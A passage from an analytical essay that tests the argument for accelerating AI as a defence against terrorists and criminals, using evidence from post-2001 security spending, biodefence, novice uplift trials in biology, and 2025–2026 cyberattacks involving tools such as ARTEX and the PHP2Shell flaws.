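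Deaths per bomb would be a better measure, but it is ambiguous too. Suppose the number of bombs doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while deaths stay at 100. Deaths per bomb have halved, but this might be because armour has improved, because less skilled people are making the bombs, or because troops are finding and counting more of the duds. Comparing units with and without a piece of equipment would help, except that commanders tend to send the best equipment to the most dangerous roads.

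Without such evidence, premise 6 is hard to judge. Nobody has shown that a cheaper measure could have replaced the jammers, but the Pentagon also had little basis for saying whether spending its next billion dollars on jammers, armour or informants would save the most lives.

### The one percent doctrine

Officials tolerate weak evidence more easily when they believe the worst case is too terrible to risk. The best-known expression of this belief comes from Vice President Dick Cheney, as reported in a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, who reads out the passage in an interview for PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*. After a briefing about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that analysis and the weight of the evidence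 were not the point.

Cheney had some reason to worry. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that a Libyan informant had told the CIA that the scientists' organisation once approached Libya about helping it to build nuclear weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 had shown that somebody was willing to use a biological weapon. The doctrine explains the spending on surveillance and security at home better than it explains JIEDDO, since the bombs in Iraq were a certain threat that was killing soldiers every week.

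Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1 per cent threat as a certainty, since nearly anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening. It concludes that the doctrine served mainly as a reason to ignore unwelcome analysis. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies, because it would require building stronger AI if there were a 1 per cent chance that terrorists would misuse AI, and forbid building it if there were a 1 per cent chance that they would steal it.

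### How many attacks would justify the cost

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart propose replacing worst-case thinking with the cost-benefit tests that governments already apply to nuclear power stations and pollution. They calculate the yearly benefit of a security measure by multiplying the probability of a successful attack without the measure, the losses from such an attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes.

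They apply this to the increase in American spending on homeland security after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. That figure includes $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments, but not the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assume that older measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by half, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent of the original risk. They consider both assumptions generous to the government.

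The same test can show how many attacks a year there would have to be without the spending for it to break even. Mueller and Stewart put the losses from a successful bomb in Times Square at $100 million, which they regard as high. At that figure, the break-even point is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day. The number would be lower if each attack caused greater losses.

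| Type of attack | Losses per attack | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb in Times Square | $100 million | 1,667 |
| London transport bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.8 |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 0.03, or one every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending as a whole failed the test, in most cases spectacularly. They say that some individual measures may pass, such as stronger cockpit doors. They also cite an estimate that security delays at airports caused about 500 extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead of fly.

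The main objection is that averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. An attack with a one in thirty chance of happening each year has about a 71 per cent chance of not happening in a given decade, so a quiet decade is weak evidence that the danger is small.

The table also treats each type of attack separately, although the same spending might prevent several types. If the country would otherwise suffer ten Times Square bombs and one London-style attack every year, and another 11 September every ten years, losses would average $26 billion a year. Removing 45 per cent of those losses would be worth about $12 billion, far less than the $75 billion cost. Adding a 1 per cent yearly chance of the nuclear attack raises the benefit to about $34 billion, still below the cost, while a 3 per cent chance raises it to about $79 billion, just above the cost. Whether the spending is justified can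 therefore depend on whether the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 per cent or 3 per cent, which nobody can measure reliably.

Mueller and Stewart offer insurance prices as evidence that the risk is low. In 2009 the typical terrorism premium on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies an annual risk of less than one in thirty thousand. But the US government had agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, so the premiums may understate the risk of a very large attack.

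Their better reply is that someone who fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing nuclear attacks, not on homeland security in general. Similarly, a small chance that terrorists will use AI to cause a catastrophe could justify spending very large sums, but it would not show that the money should go to a more capable general model rather than a measure against that particular catastrophe.

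Mueller and Stewart accept that the future may not resemble the past, but they want people who predict a sudden jump in terrorists' abilities to explain why it would happen. They recall that in 1996, soon after a Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, a leading scholar wrote that some terrorist groups "almost certainly" would use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. Fifteen years later, Mueller and Stewart judged that this had not happened. AI could be a reason to expect such a jump if it gives ordinary criminals and terrorists skills that only specialists used to have.

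## Biodefence after the anthrax letters, and AI in biology

A sudden jump in terrorists' abilities would be most dangerous in biology, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. The United States has spent heavily to prepare for a biological attack since 2001, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria. Anthrax is often fatal but does not normally pass from person to person. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute.

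### The letters and the suspect

The letters went to three media offices and two US senators in September and October 2001. According to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), 22 people caught anthrax and five died, including two postal workers. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for two months, and Washington's main mail-sorting centre stayed shut for more than two years.

Investigators spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had once worked at the Army institute. The government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million in 2008, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on eliminating him as a suspect. By then the FBI had settled on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the institute who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died by suicide in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges, so the case against him never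 went to trial.

Part of that case was scientific. The FBI had linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care, and a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports the committee's main finding, that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Good Morning America reported that the committee found the spores "consistent with" the flask, but thought someone must have grown them again afterwards, and could not rule out other sources. The Justice Department replied that it had never relied on science alone. The committee had not reviewed the detective work, which the department considered a significant body of evidence.

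The committee neither cleared Ivins nor confirmed his guilt, and the FBI's conclusion is still the official one. The case matters here mainly because, if the FBI is right, the worst biological attack in American history came from inside the programme meant to prevent such attacks. Investigators suspected that Ivins wanted to revive interest in his vaccine work, which was in trouble before the letters and received much more support after them.

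### More laboratories and more insiders

Federal spending on civilian biodefence grew from roughly half a billion dollars in 2001 to several billion a year by the middle of the decade. Much of it paid for research that requires high-containment laboratories, which have sealed rooms and filtered air. The GAO reported in 2009 that the number of American laboratories at the highest level of containment had grown from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. At the next level down, the number of laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous pathogens rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No federal agency was responsible for tracking how many such laboratories the country had or needed.

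More laboratories meant more people with access. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing that access in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 1 per cent. With 10,000, it is about 9.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, but the risk grows with the number of insiders unless vetting improves.

Vetting was poor at the time of the letters. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* reports that a panel of experts, authorised by a federal judge, examined Ivins's mental health. The panel found that his medical history contained information that should have disqualified him, and that nobody had followed it up. The government has since introduced background checks for everyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens, and continuing assessments for those who work with the worst of them.

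Accidents are a risk too. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that staff at an Army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade, believing they had killed it. The samples had gone to at least 86 laboratories. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

The Ivins case is direct evidence against premise 5 of the defensive argument, that building a defence does not itself supply attackers or create a comparable danger. An AI company faces a similar problem when it gives biologists a model without the usual safeguards, since one of them may use it to prepare an attack. The company has some advantages over a laboratory, because it can record what each user asks and cut off access at once, whereas a laboratory has no record of how a stolen vial is used.

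### What biodefence delivered

The spending also saved lives. The national stockpile supplied antibiotics during the 2001 attacks, and the government later added anthrax treatments and enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Biodefence money helped develop a newer smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, and American clinics gave more than a million doses of it after the 2022 outbreak began. US defence and biodefence agencies also helped fund an Ebola vaccine and early work on the mRNA technology behind two of the main Covid-19 vaccines.

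Other projects did badly. In 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, but cancelled the contract two years later when the company could not start a trial on time. BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities, detected naturally occurring microbes 149 times between 2003 and 2014, according to the GAO, and none of the alerts came from an attack.

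Most of the proven benefits of biodefence were against natural disease. The United States has not suffered another attack like the anthrax letters, but this could be because biodefence deterred attackers or because hardly anyone was trying. Supporters can fairly argue that a vaccine works the same way however an outbreak began, so biodefence may be worth its cost even if terrorists never attack. AI that designs medicines may be worth its cost for the same reason, but the purpose of building it would then be to treat disease rather than to counter terrorism.

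### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995 it made several attempts to spread disease in and around Tokyo, none of which is known to have killed anyone. In at least one attempt, the microbe was a harmless strain.

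Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues later interviewed members in prison. They concluded that the sect's strict hierarchy had helped it to start and pay for its weapons programmes but had distorted how members judged their progress. They also found that chemical weapons had been easier for the sect than biological ones. Their findings are some of the best evidence that money and determination are not enough to succeed with biological weapons.

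But one failure thirty years ago is a limited guide to the present. Biological tools have become much cheaper since then. Aum's scientists could not ask outsiders to check their work without giving themselves away, and an AI model could now do some of that checking in private. Whether AI makes such weapons much easier to produce depends on how much groups like Aum fail because of ignorance, which a model can correct, and how much they fail because of poor laboratory skills and bad management.

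### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about their models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Bengio and colleagues explain in the International AI Safety Report that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though its tests had found no definitive evidence of this.

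The next month, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach a level it calls "High". A model at this level could give novices with basic relevant training enough help to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It treated ChatGPT agent, released that July, as its first High model in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Bengio and colleagues note that this was also a precaution, taken without definitive evidence.

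Both companies therefore judged the danger possible and acted as if it were real. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, whose burden is small compared with the harm of a pandemic, but it is a weaker reason to build more capable models, since those would also have the dangerous ability.

By 2026, OpenAI was also presenting frontier AI as a defence. Its June action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), says the company wants trusted partners to have strong defensive tools before "less responsible" people can use similar AI to do harm. OpenAI promises vetted institutions access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, and wants AI to speed up medicines, early warning and diagnosis. This resembles the defensive argument, but most of the plan is about early access and use, and it gives little reason why the next model should arrive sooner.

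CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This wording does not show what the scientists intended. They were already trained, whereas most published tests of AI's uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's ability to do harm, concern novices.

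### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial, which found no clear uplift from AI models. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

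Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). With nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most procedures and finished one task about six days sooner. But they came to think less of the models' help over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

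AI made much more difference to tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and over 17 per cent with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds; the accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials. On one set of long written answers, the group with AI did no better than the group without it.

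The two trials' results may differ because models can supply knowledge but not practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Wrong advice may also have contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that required no laboratory work. Models from 2026 no longer made those mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that new trials could find more uplift.

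Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. The low completion rates in the trial are some evidence against this, since most participants failed even with a laboratory and materials provided. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and work with others.

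The models are far better than they were at answering questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test, on which experts typically score 21.6 per cent. That was only about three points better than the previous flagship, and SecureBio saw no overall step change in biological ability. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

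The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. The trial compared how well Beam and the open-weight model Kimi K3 helped novices write a plan for a hypothetical biological weapon. It involved no laboratory work, and the company says it was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with one that people can already download is reasonable for estimating how much danger the release adds. But if every developer does this, each may find only a small increase while the total danger keeps growing.

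Anthropic's own trials suggest that uplift has been increasing, at least on written tasks. The company found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in 2024. In 2025 it reported that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. In 2026 it found that even biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI (0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 with the internet alone), although no plan was fully workable. These trials used different participants and tasks, so the figures do not establish a trend.

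The evidence moderately supports premise 1, that the threat is serious. Nobody has shown that AI lets an untrained person make a biological weapon, but the most reassuring trial tested models that are now well over a year old. Trained people may matter more and are harder to study. Ivins needed no AI, but a chemist or biologist with some of the necessary skills might need help with the rest. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI will mainly help such people or novices.

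### Which side biology favours

Bengio and colleagues write that the same AI abilities serve medicine and weapons, and that the evidence of real-world uplift is mixed. They do not say whether AI in biology will help attackers or defenders more. Besides chatbots, they consider specialised tools that design or analyse biological molecules. One study they cite found that 23 per cent of the most capable of these tools had high potential for misuse, and nearly two thirds of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Holding back general models therefore cannot keep all the relevant AI from attackers.

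They do think AI is likely to be a key part of the answer, by detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs, especially because current safeguards are weak. This is probably the best support for the defensive argument in biology. If dangerous tools are already public, restricting the next model will not remove them, but a better model might find a treatment.

The difficulty is getting the treatment to people in time. When a browser maker finds a flaw, it can test a fix on thousands of machines within hours, copy it for nothing and send it to nearly everyone within days. If the fix causes trouble, the maker can usually withdraw it. A vaccine, by contrast, goes into healthy people whose bodies differ, and nobody can take it out. Researchers have to give it to volunteers and wait, first to see whether it harms them and then for enough unvaccinated people to fall ill to show whether it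 works. Factories have to make every dose, clinics have to deliver it, and people have to agree to take it.

Little of this time goes on design, as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows. Moderna settled the design on 13 January 2020, about two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled, which was extraordinarily fast.

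That calculation somewhat understates how much AI could help. Moderna could move quickly because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses, and better models could shorten such work for less familiar diseases. They might also identify candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or improve manufacturing. Still, Bengio and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins often do not work as intended, so laboratories have to test them. OpenAI's plan likewise states that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing, clinics and trust.

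A head start of a few months therefore helps defenders less in biology than in software. If open-weight models are only months behind in biology, as they are in general ability, attackers would have a comparable model long before even the fastest vaccine reached the public. Attackers also need time in a laboratory, which restores part of the defenders' head start, but defenders usually don't know which disease to prepare for until people fall ill.

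### Defences that do not depend on frontier AI

Several other defences need no frontier model, and some work against diseases that nobody has identified yet.

| Defence | What a more capable model could add | What mainly limits the defence now |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccines and drugs | Faster and better designs | Trials, factories and delivery |
| DNA synthesis screening | Better recognition of unfamiliar dangerous sequences | Rules that are voluntary or incomplete |
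| Wastewater monitoring | Better sorting of unusual signals | Funding, coverage and officials ready to act |
| Air filtration | Little | The cost of equipping and maintaining buildings |
| Protective masks | Perhaps better materials | Stocks, fit and willingness to wear them |

In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check what each customer has ordered and who the customer is. Most large suppliers already do this, often voluntarily. Screening would stop some attackers before they had anything to release, whether or not they had used AI. AI can help suppliers keep their screening lists and software up to date, but a legal duty to screen would probably do more at present than a more capable AI model.

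Wastewater monitoring gives warning only once people are infected, but it can do so before many of them see a doctor. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered extra vaccinations to children in the city although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis there. Newer systems read all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal unfamiliar microbes as well as known ones. AI is well suited to sorting through so much data, though the task may not need the most capable general model.

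Air filters and masks work even when nobody knows which disease to expect. A good filter removes airborne particles whatever microbe they carry, so an attacker cannot get round it by choosing another virus. A building owner can install one years before an attack and benefit from fewer colds in the meantime. Filters and masks do not protect against everything, since some diseases spread by touch, food or insects, and people take masks off to eat.

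These measures count heavily against premise 6, that no cheaper or safer measure would do as well. Unlike research on dangerous pathogens, they also create no expertise for an attacker to steal. OpenAI itself supports them, and its 2026 plan mentions clean-air technology, better respiratory protection and stronger synthesis screening alongside its own models.

A supporter of acceleration could answer that governments have known about most of these measures for years and have done little. After the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States did not properly replace the masks it had handed out from its stockpile. In March 2020, officials said the country had about 1 per cent of the high-grade masks it would need for a full year of a pandemic. AI companies are spending their own money and do not need a vote in Congress. On this argument, if society will not buy filters, a better AI model might be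 the defence it gets in practice.

This is a good reason for companies to use their models for biodefence, but it doesn't remove the delay between designing a vaccine and giving it to people. The same governments that neglected masks would have to pay for trials, reserve factories and persuade people to be vaccinated. There is a better case for stronger models in treating people already infected, which no filter can do, and in developing drugs that work against whole families of viruses before anyone knows which one will cause the next outbreak. Developers could pursue both with specialised models for vetted laboratories, provided they watch those laboratories more closely than the Army watched its own.

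## What criminals and terrorists have done with AI

Criminals have used AI to steal data, extort money and attack banks, but as far as the public knows, nobody has used it to start an epidemic. The record so far supports premise 1, that the non-state threat is serious, in the case of criminals. It gives little evidence about terrorists, and governments probably carried out many of the most alarming attacks in it.

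### The extortion campaign of August 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations within about a month and demand money for it. According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person with AI agents could now carry out an operation that might once have needed a team of skilled people.

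If all 17 victims had paid the highest demand, the hacker would have made $8.5 million. That is a small share of what ransomware victims paid in 2024, which Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated at about $800 million. The case matters more as evidence that AI can make criminals more capable, because one person did the work of a team.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also covers a criminal who sold AI-written ransomware to other criminals, and North Koreans who used AI to get remote jobs by fraud. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own models, and nobody else could see most of that activity. The cases show what some criminals have done, but not how common this is or how many criminals use models that nobody monitors. In November 2025 Anthropic also reported a spying campaign, but it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group,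 so this isn't evidence about criminals.

### ARTEX, a free tool for criminals and spies

A year later, attackers no longer had to set up an AI agent themselves. ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, which means breaking into an organisation's systems at its request to find weak points. It connects a language model to hacking tools, and the user only has to describe a goal in words. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026, from an account that the press traced to a Chinese security engineer.

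Attackers were using ARTEX by the end of that month, according to the FBI's November alert, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. The FBI wrote that people with "minimal technical expertise" could now attack several targets at once, and that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Thieves took personal information about roughly 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations.

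The developer said in October that malicious actors had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and took it down. By then other people had copied and modified it, and a paid version was available, so withdrawing it did not take it away from attackers. ARTEX was a tool for testing security, and it reached attackers within weeks of its release. This is further evidence against premise 5, the claim that building a defence does not itself supply attackers.

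ARTEX is also evidence that gangs do not always have to wait for new capabilities to spread from the leading laboratories. It can work with any language model, so attackers gained a good deal from better software for using models they already had. But the same software would have achieved little with the models of 2023.

At the end of November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) adds that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, using the same methods and targeting the same vulnerabilities as before. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026)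 reports that firms which help hacking victims had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than in the previous year. Those figures don't separate attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't, or criminals from states.

### The thin evidence on terrorists

The public evidence of terrorists using AI is mostly of individuals asking chatbots questions and of propaganda. Police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, though the FBI treated his death mainly as a suicide. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in what the FBI called an act of terrorism. According to court papers, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Supporters of Islamic State have used AI to make propaganda videos in the style of news broadcasts.

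Neither bombing shows much uplift from AI. People built similar bombs long before chatbots existed, and OpenAI said ChatGPT gave the Las Vegas bomber information already available on the internet. AI may have saved both men some time.

More serious uses could easily be missing from the public record. Police rarely publish details of plots they are still investigating, and a model that runs on a terrorist's own computer leaves no record with an AI company. The FBI describes ARTEX's users as criminals and nation-states, but a terrorist group could download the tool as easily as a gang. For now, the claim that terrorists will do great harm with AI is a forecast. Mueller and Stewart asked people who predict a sudden jump in terrorists' abilities to explain what would cause it. Tools like ARTEX are a reasonable explanation for a jump in hacking ability, though terrorists have so far shown much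 more interest in bombs, guns and vehicles.

### Who is behind the attacks

In the year to May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a lecture hosted by RUSI, a defence think tank, that about 75 per cent were believed to be linked to states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* also reports his complaint that many significant incidents are still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place".

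On those figures, stopping every criminal and terrorist, but no states, would have prevented at most about 50 of 200 incidents. The count does not measure the damage each incident did, and attribution is often uncertain.

The proportions are very different outside critical infrastructure. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, whose data end in October 2024, found ransomware in 44 per cent of breaches and an espionage motive in only 17 per cent. A dentist or a small manufacturer mainly has to fear criminals, while an electricity company or a ministry has to fear both criminals and states. People who argue for acceleration often combine the two threats by describing a criminal gang's attack on a power grid.

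The two kinds of attacker are also hard to tell apart. They use the same tools. Greig reports that Microsoft saw Chinese state-backed groups using ARTEX, and that Amazon saw Chinese hackers using a similar program, Cairn, against universities in Asia. States hire private firms as well. *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a group called QTFY that sold hacking services to the Chinese government and to others. Some states also commit crimes for money. Verizon found a financial motive in about 28 per cent of incidents involving state actors, and North Korea's fraudulent remote workers earn money for their government.

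Early reports of an attack often leave open who was responsible. On 5 December 2026, the FBI issued another notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), about largely automated attacks since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify who was behind them. A day earlier, Bosch (2026) had reported in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* that US officials believed attackers had used ARTEX in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. A reader who knew only that unskilled people can use ARTEX might have assumed that criminals were responsible.

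Different measures work against criminals and states. Criminals depend on models that other people have built, so checking customers, monitoring accounts and delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models can all hold them back. They also need to be paid, so governments can restrict ransom payments or seize the money. Most of these measures are less effective against a state that can train its own models and does not need a ransom. Sanctions, diplomacy and the threat of retaliation work better against such a state.

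Accelerating AI may lengthen defenders' head start more against states, which can develop capabilities themselves, than against gangs. But a rival state may speed up too, and governments would have to weigh acceleration against agreements to slow down. Someone who wants faster AI because of China should argue for that openly, because evidence about Chinese spies doesn't show that criminals are the reason to hurry.

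### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 many security experts expected the first worldwide wave of attacks on flaws that AI had helped to expose. The two old flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. They could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password.

Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024. Nobody could work out how to exploit them, so the maintainers didn't fix them. In 2026 a security company, Calif, used AI to help develop working exploits. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and they spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release.

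| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Security companies see the first attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | The PHP Foundation releases emergency patches |
| 22 October | Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan know of no successful attack |
| 23–24 October | An attacker breaks into most of 24 firewalls, as a security company later reports |
| 26 October | Publicly known successes are still limited to decoy servers |
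| 29 October | The press reports the firewall break-ins |
| 23 November | The press reports a related flaw that reopens the same route |

The flaws did not stay completely secret. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to four days before the patch was released, and *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) also says they leaked before the patch. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites could be fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Japanese banks took services offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*).

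The expected wave of successful attacks did not come. Attackers made millions of attempts in the first days, but the PHP2Shell flaws were hard to exploit and most attempts failed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The security company GreyNoise, which runs its own decoys, had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes by 28 October, with both successes coming from the same address (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Many of those attempts hit decoys that were not vulnerable, so the success rate against a vulnerable server would have been higher. The analyst Adrian Sanabria judged at the time that none of the publicly available exploits worked, and warned that defenders had been lucky "SO FAR"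 (Sanabria's capitals).

Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports findings from the security company Dream about an attacker who targeted firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network. The attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and broke into 24 of them. In 22, the attacker only left a way to return. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and there the attacker went on to steal passwords and map the internal network.

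Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese actor because of the language and tools involved and the attacker's use of the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. Those clues do not prove that the attacker worked for the Chinese government, but the choice of target suggests spying rather than theft for profit. The attacker had also installed Claude Code. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

PHP2Shell gives some support to premise 2 of the defensive argument, that defenders lack capability. Human researchers had seen the bugs in 2024 but thought them harmless, and nobody fixed them until AI helped show they were dangerous. But Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, puts part of the blame on a backlog of old problems in the code, which the foundation had little money to clear. Its director told Reuters that it had one full-time member of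 staff. A few more engineers might have fixed the bugs in 2024 without waiting for proof that somebody could exploit them.

Early access probably did more good than any other measure. The largest hosts installed the fixes before most attackers knew the flaws existed, which protected millions of websites whose owners did nothing. Firewalls, routers and other devices with PHP built in were harder to protect, because their owners usually had to wait for the manufacturer to supply the fixes. The fixes were also incomplete. A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a related flaw had reopened the same route of attack.

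### What the official warnings recommend

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and says "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies say AI already makes attacks faster and more sophisticated, and they expect it to improve defence "over time". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connects the warning to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may soon catch up with American AI, so states were again a large part of the worry.

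In a December blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC argues that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

Both agencies treat frontier AI as urgent, so people who want to accelerate AI can quote their warnings, but the agencies present progress at the frontier as something to prepare for. Their practical advice is mostly old. In the lecture, Horne refers organisations to NCSC guidance on improving their security foundations. The NCSC titled its own alert about tools like ARTEX *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically and to have a person approve payments.

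| Advice | Does it need a more capable model? |
|---|---|
| Install security updates promptly, starting with the riskiest flaws | No, though AI can help to write and test the updates |
| Take systems off the internet, divide up networks and use logins that resist phishing | No |
| Cut off a compromised machine automatically | Usually not, because fixed rules can do much of this |
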